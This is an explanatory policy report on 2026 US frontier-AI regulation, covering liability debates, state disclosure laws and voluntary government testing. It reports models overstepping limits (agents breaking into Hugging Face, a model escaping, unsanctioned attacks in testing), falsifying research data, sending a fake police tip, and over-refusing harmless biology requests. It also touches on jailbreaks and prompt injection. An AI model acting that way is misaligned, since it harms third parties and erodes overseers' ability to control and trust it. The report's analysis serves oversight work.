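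David Sacks, a venture investor who was the White House's AI czar until March 2026, concludes that developers need no special inspectors. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were asking the government to help slow the field down. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks replied they were free to slow down by themselves. He accused companies of wanting antitrust law suspended "so you can form a cartel", and told them to stop demanding an approval process that would supersede product liability. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he described fears that AI could harm people as "becoming a panic".

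Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also prefers liability to new rules. He told Congress that safety is best guaranteed when "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). He also worries about inspection itself. Pringle (2026), in *If AI is going to destroy humanity, Scott Bessent says hyperscalers*, reports that he refuses to let government become a "liability shield" for AI companies. A developer whose model had passed an official inspection could tell a court that it had done everything the government asked. That is a serious risk, but lawmakers can avoid it by stating in the law that compliance is no defence.

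Inspectors may also end up serving the companies they inspect. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, argued at a hearing in 2023 that agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate". He proposed letting anyone harmed by AI sue instead. Marcus, a witness at the hearing, reproduces the exchange in *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy* (2026). The EU's experience lends Hawley's point some support, since its small evaluation unit has to rely heavily on what developers choose to explain.

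Regulating training can also affect competition. Dean Ball, co-author of the paper on entity-based regulation, argues in a draft federal statute that differing state rules on training, evaluation and release impose undue burdens, particularly on startups and open-source communities. Compliance has fixed costs. If an audit and the staff to support it cost $5 million a year, they would equal 5 percent of the cost of a $100 million training run but 0.5 percent of the cost of a $1 billion one.

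SB 1047's cost threshold would have spared most startups these expenses. Open-source developers had a stronger objection. The bill's testing procedure had to account for what other people might do by modifying the model, including removing its safeguards, and a company that publishes its weights can't control that. A cautious company might stop publishing its weights, and the startups and researchers who build on free models would lose them. But the same lack of control is also a reason to regulate these models, because a company couldn't control how people modified a published model that proved dangerous.

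Ball doesn't reject rules on AI development altogether. His draft would leave states in charge of AI uses and of general law, such as consumer protection and civil rights, and put developers' obligations into one national framework. This is an argument against having fifty state versions of SB 1047, but it is compatible with a single federal version.

### Acne prescriptions in Utah and the end of Character.AI

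On 5 October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review describes the conditions in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the decisions after prescriptions are issued for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

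This rule requires permission for a product, and in that respect it is stricter than any requirement for frontier models in EU law or SB 1047. None of its conditions depends on training compute. The stages make sense because mistakes in acne treatment tend to be small and visible. A poor choice of cream affects one patient, a doctor can correct it, and reviewers learn from the first 100 cases before they relax the checks.

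Sampling users, however, is unlikely to reveal rare disastrous uses. Suppose one user in ten million gets decisive help from a model in making a pathogen. The chance that a review of 500 randomly chosen users includes that person is 1 in 20,000. Testers have to look for this danger in the model itself, preferably before release.

The pressure on Character.AI, which offered companion chatbots, came from lawsuits that families brought over the deaths of users who were minors. In one, *Garcia v. Character.AI*, the court allowed a product liability claim to proceed, according to the UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*. The ruling helped later claimants because companies had been able to argue that software is not a product. It did not establish that the chatbot had caused a death.

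Character.AI, which investors had once valued at more than $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). In December a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of just over $32 million, according to the company's announcement. The sale still needs court approval. The service is due to continue under its new owner, without the accounts or data of users under 18.

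The lawsuits may not have caused the bankruptcy. Either way, the case weakens the argument for relying on liability alone. The suits began only after children had died, and people with unpaid claims against a bankrupt company generally have to share its remaining assets with other creditors.

### Lawsuits as a substitute for inspection

Bessent and Sacks say existing liability law is enough. Legal experts doubt this, particularly for AI agents. Stanciuc notes that the main US hacking law requires proof of intent, and it is hard to show that anyone intended what an agent did on its own. Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, expects cases in which an agent does something that would be criminal if a person did it, "and yet no one could be liable". Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, adds that few precedents establish how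 careful a developer has to be, or how to divide blame between the developer and the customer who gave the agent its instructions.

Members of Congress have responded with bills that differ over how much an injured person should have to prove. In an ordinary negligence suit, the claimant must show that the developer was careless, which is difficult when the evidence is in the developer's training records. On 7 October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft that would remove this requirement. The Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act, or CLAIM Act (Targeted News Service), would hold developers responsible for harm done by their agents even if the developers had taken reasonable care. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue. For example, a company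 whose servers an agent had damaged could have a claim even if it had never bought the product.

Hawley has backed two narrower bills. The first, introduced with Democratic senator Dick Durbin, would classify AI systems as products so that people can bring product liability claims (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, 2025). A Senate Judiciary Committee summary lists defective design and failure to warn among the grounds for suing a developer. The second, with Democratic senator Chris Murphy, covers hacking by AI agents and would make developers liable for not taking reasonable steps to restrict their models' hacking abilities. The liability would be criminal as well as civil and would extend to the agents' operators, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham,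 2026).

A 2025 bill by Senator Cynthia Lummis would instead have given developers immunity when licensed professionals, such as doctors and lawyers, used their tools. In return, developers would have had to publish a description of the model and its key design specifications, according to PYMNTS.

Hawley has changed his mind, or at least his emphasis, since 2023. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, now counts him as a firm champion of both liability and regulation. Marcus has supported both throughout. At the 2023 hearing, he told Hawley that litigation "can take a decade or more". Hawley answered that the threat of a suit is powerful in itself, and he was right that a company may take care today to avoid a judgment years from now. But the threat works best when companies can predict what a court will punish, and they can't yet do that for AI agents.

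A catastrophe could also cost more than the company has. Suppose a developer is worth $50 billion and faces a 1-in-1,000 chance of an accident that would do $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, so society gains from any precaution that removes the risk for less. But the company can lose at most $50 billion, so its own expected loss is only $50 million, and liability gives it no financial reason to spend more than that. Trahan's draft would not close this gap, because a stricter standard of liability doesn't give the company more money. Compulsory insurance would help up to the limit of the policy. Punitive damages after smaller accidents might also help, and SB 1047 would have let the attorney general seek them, but California law reserves them for malice, oppression or fraud.

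Product liability also fits poorly when the harm involves no product. The EU's directive, for example, offers little for accidents during development. American claimants can try other kinds of suit, and California has sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face during a test. But if a foreign government stole a model's weights and used them in an attack, the victims could probably recover damages only from the developer, and under a negligence rule they would have to show that it had guarded the weights carelessly.

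Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants both kinds of rule. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, sets out principles for a federal law on frontier development, including risk assessments and outside testing. It adds that AI companies should remain liable for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they comply with the new law. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes this passage and agrees that liability alone is not enough. Amodei's standard is easier on companies like his own than Trahan's would be, since a developer that took reasonable care would owe nothing.

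SB 1047 had already combined the two in roughly this way. In deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could have considered how good its safety protocol was, whether staff had followed it, and how it compared with those of similar developers. The California Legislature made these factors "relevant but not conclusive", so a well-written protocol would have helped a developer in court but not guaranteed a win. Records from before the accident would have given the court evidence on these factors.

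The Trump administration has also found that it needs such information. On 9 October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent police a fake tip during testing, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told developers that they "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models". It threatened consequences for late notification but, Eastland reports, did not specify them. Nobody can sue over an incident that the developer keeps secret, so even a policy built on lawsuits depends on some disclosure from inside the company.

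## Disclosure laws in US states and disclosure bills in Congress

### The federal reporting rule of 2023

The first US rule on reporting training runs was federal and lasted less than 15 months. In October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, the Executive Office of the President's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023). It directed the Secretary of Commerce to require regular reports from any company that was building, or showed that it intended to build, a general-purpose model with abilities that could seriously threaten national security or public safety. The company had to report its ongoing and planned training runs, how it protected them from attack, who held the model's weights, and how the model had performed in red-team (adversarial) tests.

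Until the Secretary set other criteria, the order applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if they were trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA.

The order also required anyone who acquired a computing cluster with a peak speed of 10^20 operations per second to report its location and total computing power. A cluster that fast would contain 100,000 of the chips in the example run and, at 40 percent of peak speed, could finish a 10^26-operation run in about 29 days. Officials could have used these reports to compare a developer's stated plans with the machines it had.

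The order only required companies to disclose information, including the results of tests they had run to see whether their models could help with biological weapons, hack computers or replicate themselves. Companies didn't need anyone's approval to start a training run or release a model.

President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which the law firm Alston & Bird (2026) summarises as directing agencies to remove regulatory barriers to AI innovation. Biden had based the reporting rule on an existing law, the Defense Production Act, so Trump could end it without a vote in Congress. State legislatures passed the next reporting rules, and a president cannot revoke state laws.

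### What California's SB 53 requires

After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom convened a group of experts, who published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025). The report recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Senator Wiener's second bill, SB 53, drew on that advice. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened the bill.

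*California SB 53* (2025) defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, or has started a run meant to exceed that figure. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties fall on large developers. A lab that had raised billions from investors but sold nothing would therefore not count as large, however capable its models were.

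SB 53 still requires smaller frontier developers to publish a short report when they release a model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading the public about catastrophic risk. But its civil penalties apply only to large developers, so a small one that ignored these duties would face no fine under SB 53.

A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten matters, including how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, protects unreleased weights, uses outside assessors, and manages risks from its own internal use of its models. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change within 30 days, along with the reasons for the change.

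SB 53 sets no minimum for what a developer must promise in its framework. It mainly makes those promises enforceable, by letting the attorney general sue a large developer that breaks its own framework. This gives companies a reason to keep the wording vague. A company can also drop a promise if it publishes an explanation.

"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

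When a developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish a transparency report. A small developer need only list the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part, though it may lawfully report that none did. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details if they describe the kind of information removed, explain why, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

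SB 53 doesn't require a transparency report for a model that the developer keeps in-house. It partly fills this gap by requiring large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries are confidential and exempt from public-records requests, so the public can't check them, but developers can be franker than they would be in a published document.

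Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or theft of them, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
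- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

Under these definitions, for example, a developer would not have to report that a foreign intelligence service had copied a model's weights if nobody had yet been hurt. The EU's Code of Practice calls for a report of a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, even if nobody has been hurt.

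SB 53 protects employees from retaliation for reporting a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. If an employee shows in court that their report contributed to the retaliation, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates.

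However, these protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. An engineer on a product team who came across a dangerous test result could still report a violation under California's general whistleblower law. That law is less help if the danger is real but the company has broken no rule, which is quite likely because the AI law contains so few substantive rules.

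The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can seek it. For a company just over the revenue threshold, that is 0.2 percent of annual revenue. The EU can fine a company of similar size up to €15 million. For the largest developers, the lawsuit and publicity would probably matter more than the fine.

SB 53 doesn't require a developer to tell the state that it is starting a training run or how much computing power it used, so on this point it requires less than Biden's order did. It also doesn't require the developer to run any particular test, admit an outside tester, hire an auditor or get permission before training, using or releasing a model.

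### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would change it, because in her view the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her memorandum). On 27 March 2026, she signed amendments that replaced most of the act with text from California's law. The two laws now require identical frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

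The version published by the New York State Senate (2026) still differs from SB 53 in several ways. It gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident instead of 15 days, and it has no whistleblower section. It also creates an office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers, which can write rules and consider additional reporting requirements. The office may turn out to be the most important difference, since it could respond to a new kind of risk without waiting for the legislature.

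A large developer must also file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people. This requirement differs from a licence because the statement contains no information about the model's safety, and the act gives the office no power to reject a statement because a model is dangerous. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day.

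The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, goes furthest of the state laws. It copies most of California's SB 53, adopts New York's 72-hour deadline and disclosure statement, and adds an annual independent audit. The audit requirement has "no analog in California or New York law", according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

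| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
| Required outside audit | None | None | Every year |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Own whistleblower protections | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

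All three laws use the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue.

In Illinois, the developer will choose and pay the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier-model safety. The developer must give the auditor all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, but can require it to read them on the premises and restrict note-taking. The auditor's report must assess whether the company has substantially complied with the law and whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have enough authority. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

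Under the act, Illinois officials can ask to see the report, but the developer may withhold trade secrets and security details from even the state's copy. A bill that Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced in the New York State Senate (2026) in May would let state officials inspect the unredacted version. It would also require auditors to obtain state accreditation from 2029.

The Illinois audit checks the company's compliance, so an auditor could complete it without testing a model. The audit is also annual, so a model could be on sale for months before an auditor checked whether the company had followed its framework in releasing it.

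OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, while Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, called the audit requirement "all liability and no standards", according to Gadget Review's *America's Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois*. The group is right about standards, because the act requires auditors to follow generally accepted standards and the field doesn't have any yet, though auditors have until 2028 to agree on some. The complaint about liability is weaker, because the maximum penalties are small for companies the size of OpenAI and Anthropic, and the act gives private parties no right to sue over violations.

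The law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the Illinois act as an addition to a patchwork of state AI laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) instead describes the three statutes as a de facto national standard, since the leading developers operate in all three states. The second description seems more accurate for frontier models, because a company that publishes one framework, reports incidents within 72 hours and hires an auditor will meet most requirements of all three laws.

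### The first year under SB 53

California has not yet published an official account of what has been reported under SB 53. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report on critical safety incidents, and the attorney general must do the same for whistleblower reports. Both reports will contain only anonymised, combined information. The state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the compute and revenue thresholds, but only the legislature can change them.

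Some of what SB 53 produced in 2026 already existed. The legislature acknowledged in the law that major developers were voluntarily publishing safety frameworks, though not all did so consistently or in enough detail. The law made publication compulsory and let the attorney general enforce it.

SB 53's incident rules did not cover the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI agents, and Wiener now calls that a mistake, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The law lists cyberattacks by a model working on its own as a danger, but an attack counts as a catastrophe only if it causes mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. The category for deceptive models applies only if the model deceives its developer and materially increases catastrophic risk. An agent that breaks into another company's servers without hurting anyone can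 therefore fall outside every category.

Newsom responded on 18 September with Executive Order N-9-26. According to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026), the order gave state agencies until 16 November to develop recommendations on mandatory independent verification, auditors embedded in AI companies, kill switches and wider incident reporting. On 18 November, the state announced its next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026).

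California also has two newer laws on auditors, though neither requires developers to hire an auditor. SB 813 creates a voluntary system in which the state approves independent verification organisations, and a court can consider their audits if someone later sues the developer. AB 1405 sets up a mandatory register of AI auditors from 2029. Any new requirement would probably take a while to come into force, because Moses notes that California bills ordinarily take effect the following January unless they pass as urgent measures, which requires a two-thirds vote.

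### The Carnegie report on "trust but verify"

The most detailed defence of California's approach is *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues 2026), published in November by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. The paper describes what it calls an evidence dilemma. AI changes so fast that lawmakers who act early may lock in rules that don't work, while those who wait may leave the public exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence for later policies. Companies have most of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them. Public bodies then verify what the companies report.

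Requiring disclosure first and setting detailed testing rules later is sensible when nobody knows which safety practices are best. Detailed rules written in 2023 might have required tests that later models passed without being any safer. Under SB 53, a developer can replace an outdated test without a change in the law.

However, SB 53 relies much more on trusting companies than on checking what they say. The Office of Emergency Services receives summaries and reviews incident reports, but the law gives it no power to inspect a company, question its staff or test a model. The attorney general can sue over a false statement, but first has to suspect that it is false, most likely because of a whistleblower or journalist. Even then, a wrong statement is lawful if it was reasonable and made in good faith.

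Singer and colleagues accept that the law is only a first step. They say California needs more and better capacity to evaluate models and assess companies, and must make sure that developers report enough information about serious incidents. They also want the state to prepare for recursive self-improvement. California also has to settle practical questions, including which companies the policy should cover, how detailed a safety framework should be, and how officials should identify the most important incident reports.

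One member of the report's writing group has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, and another has joined Anthropic. Dean Ball, who served on the advisory group, is now at OpenAI. Carnegie discloses these moves, which don't invalidate the analysis. They show how few experts are available to developers and regulators, and this shortage will also make independent auditors hard to find.

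### Disclosure bills in Congress

The federal government has been trying to limit state AI laws while Congress considers disclosure rules of its own. An executive order of 11 December 2025 told federal agencies to challenge state laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself. That takes a court ruling or a federal law that preempts, or displaces, state laws on the same matter.

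The narrowest federal proposal is the AI Incident Reporting Act, which Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced on 25 June 2026. According to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026), developers would have seven days to tell the Commerce Department about dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents. The department would decide which models to cover and set the reporting thresholds after consulting developers and other experts. It would have to report the most serious incidents to congressional leaders within 48 hours.

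Moran's bill covers things that SB 53 leaves out. A developer might have to report a dangerous ability discovered in testing, or a theft of model weights, before anyone was harmed. Much would depend on the thresholds, which developers would help to shape.

The bill could also simplify reporting in California, but not in New York or Illinois. All three state laws let officials accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule instead of the state's own, if the federal rule is at least substantially equivalent. The bill's seven-day deadline is stricter than California's 15 days but looser than the 72 hours in New York and Illinois. The Illinois law also requires that federal rules include an equivalent audit requirement, which a reporting bill wouldn't provide.

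A broader transparency bill appeared in the Senate on 24 September 2026. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) reports that Democrats Chris Coons and Brian Schatz and Republicans Katie Britt and James Lankford want the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies. The FTC, the main federal consumer-protection agency, has long experience of suing companies that mislead the public, so it is well placed to act when a developer breaks a published promise. It would need to hire experts or rely on another part of government to judge whether a developer's test for biological-weapons risks was adequate.

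Neither description of these bills mentions recursive self-improvement. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, addressed it in October with a framework that would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. In *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, DiMolfetta (2026) writes that this would give the federal government a closer look at AI's role in model development while a federal task force under Jay Clayton is shaping the government's relationship with developers.

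Officials might want this information early because the last few percentage points of automation can speed up AI development more than the first fifty. Suppose AI does a share p of the work of building a new model almost instantly, while people do the rest at their usual speed. The project then goes 1/(1 − p) times as fast, which is twice the original speed at 50 percent automation, ten times at 90 percent and twenty times at 95 percent. Real gains would be smaller because experiments still take computing power and time, but a government that learned about them in an annual report could be far behind. SB 53's internal-use summaries may not help, since a developer has to send one only if it has assessed catastrophic risk, and the law doesn't require the summary to state what share of the research AI performs.

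### Developers grading themselves

Moses objects that developers write most of the current disclosures themselves. He says their risk reports consistently underestimate threats and leave out important information, such as cases of models going rogue. OpenAI's failure to tell the EU about its May escape supports him, at least on incidents.

Honest disclosures can also mislead. Suppose one developer's framework treats a model as dangerous if it helps a biology student complete a third of the steps in making a pathogen, while a competitor sets the threshold at two thirds. Each tests a model that gets the student halfway. The first company has to report that its model crossed the threshold, while the second can truthfully report that its model did not. A reader comparing the two summaries would think the second company's model was safer, although the models are equally dangerous and only the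 thresholds differ.

An Illinois audit wouldn't solve this, because both companies followed their own frameworks. Compliance audits can catch a developer that violates its framework, but they don't test whether the framework is strict enough. A common minimum standard could deal with the lenient company. A second bill by Gounardes in the New York State Senate (2026) would have the state's new AI office set minimum standards for safety frameworks by July 2028.

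Self-written disclosures are still useful. An auditor needs a written commitment to check the company against, and an employee who sees the company ignoring its framework can point to the exact passage. Publication also lets lawmakers see that the two developers in the example use different thresholds. Without it, they might not know that a common standard was needed.

The claim that disclosure will provide evidence for later rules is harder to defend as the laws stand. The year's most important evidence about AI agents came from a break-in that SB 53 didn't cover. If California's first incident report in January lists no critical safety incidents, that could mean developers had a safe year, or that their failures didn't meet the definition. Aviation regulators collect reports of near misses because crashes are too rare to reveal most of what can go wrong. To learn from AI incidents before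 they kill anyone, a state would have to collect reports of near misses too, starting with unauthorised break-ins and stolen weights.

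## Voluntary government testing before release

None of the three state laws requires a developer to give its model to an outside tester before release. The leading developers do so voluntarily, under agreements with two government institutes that cannot demand a model or block its release.

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has tested frontier models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI reached agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as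 White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have had agreements since 2024, which continue on updated terms.

### How a test works

The developer first chooses a checkpoint and gives the testers access to it, usually through an interface that lets them send the model tasks while its weights stay on the company's servers. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 with a safety document, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the access several outside testers received. Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had three days with a near-final version. For two of those days it could also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering.

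Testers need the version of a model that customers will use when they check how well its safeguards work, but they need one that doesn't refuse requests when they measure what it can do. For capability tests, developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced safeguards or none.

One of OpenAI's own tests shows how much this matters. Its 60 multiple-choice questions cover the practical know-how involved in making biological weapons, and OpenAI uses an expert score of 80 percent as its benchmark. Astra scored 63 percent if refusals count as wrong and 90 percent if they count as right, so the scores don't show whether the model beats the experts. Finding out would require running the test on a version that answers every question.

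UK AISI has its own question sets in chemistry and biology. Experts average 48 percent on the chemistry set and 38 percent on the biology set. UK AISI keeps the questions private, so models are less likely to have seen the answers in training. Frontier models now score far above the experts in biology, so these questions are less useful than they used to be for identifying which models are dangerous.

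To test hacking ability, testers give models practical tasks, such as breaking into a simulated company network. UK AISI tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, its estimate had been every 8 months. Over a year, the tasks would become about 2.8 times as long at the earlier rate and almost 6 times as long at the newer one.

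Testers measure safeguards in other ways. They can send the model a fixed set of harmful and harmless requests and count the refusals in each group. They need both counts because a model that refused everything would score perfectly on the harmful requests. They can also attack the safeguards and record how long it takes to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around the model's safety rules. According to CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance*, UK AISI's testers once needed only minutes to find one and now need much longer, but they have found some way past the safeguards of every system they tested.

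The developer gets the results and can use them to fix the model, which the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes as a main purpose of the testing. In the United States, experts from other agencies can also take part in CAISI's evaluations. The public has no right to the results and learns only what the developer or the institute decides to publish. The earlier agreements between NIST and the two companies did not provide for public transparency about the tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

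### The tests of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI published results from UK AISI and several private firms. The table compares some of the private firms' results for Astra with those for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model.

| Tester | What it measured | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular | Hacking challenges solved, using real software and hardware | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
| SecureBio | Harmful biology requests refused | 82.9% | 66.2% |
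| SecureBio | Harmless biology requests allowed | 95.3% | 99% |
| Gray Swan | Estimated success of attacks hidden in outside content, within 15 attempts | 8.5% | 27.0% |
| Apollo Research | Runs in which the model falsified research data | 0.17% | 36% |

Astra was much better at hacking than its predecessor, though Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Its biology safeguards were also stricter, and they blocked 4.7 percent of harmless requests, up from 1 percent.

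UK AISI tested whether Astra would stay within the limits of a hacking exercise or attack targets outside it, in particular by trying to get malicious code into open-source software that other people use. Each run simulated a difficult exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated everything Astra's actions appeared to affect, so it could not reach a real system.

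It did so in 60 of 499 runs, or 12 percent. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, the rate fell by a factor of 30, to 2 of 500 runs, or 0.4 percent. With only two cases, the true rate under the clearer instructions could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 1.5 percent, so a company that ran thousands of similar tasks should still expect some violations.

OpenAI had run a related test, in which it gave models extremely hard hacking problems and planted a second, unauthorised target nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, attacked the planted target in 55.4 percent of runs, and Astra never did. In UK AISI's simulations, however, Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than previous OpenAI models. Both results can be accurate, because the tests put the models in different situations. This is a strong argument for outside testing, since an outsider may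 try a situation that the developer hasn't thought of. But UK AISI did not publish its full account until 28 September, 25 days after the release.

### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which gives the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency in the Defense Department, a leading role in testing. The order gave officials 60 days to set up two things.

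The first was a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The definition doesn't depend on training compute, so the order can cover models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, which fall below the state laws' threshold. By Anthropic's account, most of the Claude models it released in 2026 were trained with less than that. But the order cannot cover a model whose only dangerous capabilities are in biology.

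The second was a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. These partners are organisations, such as critical infrastructure operators, that get the model early to strengthen their defences.

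Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that offered three days would still be within the text of the order. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026). The period ends when trusted partners receive the model, which may be well before the public does. If a developer only uses a model internally, the period never starts, although the developer can still invite the government to test it.

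The order states that nothing in this part authorises mandatory licensing or any other requirement for government clearance before release. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), from the law firm Ropes & Gray, warns that the review periods and the trusted-partner scheme could still "harden into de facto compliance expectations". The government also has other means of pressure. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced hacking abilities. Developers who know this may hesitate to decline a voluntary review.

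In late July, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) found that the review process and the definition of a frontier model were both still unclear. The White House finished the framework in August but did not release it. It was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Classifying the hacking tests themselves makes sense, because a developer could otherwise train a model to do well on them and an attacker could learn which abilities worry the government. There seems to be much less reason to keep secret how long reviews last or what happens if officials find a serious problem.

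At the end of September, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes a four-point plan that focuses on independent audits and internal controls. The phrase "morally binding" suggests that the plan continues the policy of self-regulation. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the White House's AI task force, led by Jay Clayton, formally adopted its charter in mid-October. A charter allows the task force to do its work but does not establish how the government tests a model.

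### The case for voluntary testing

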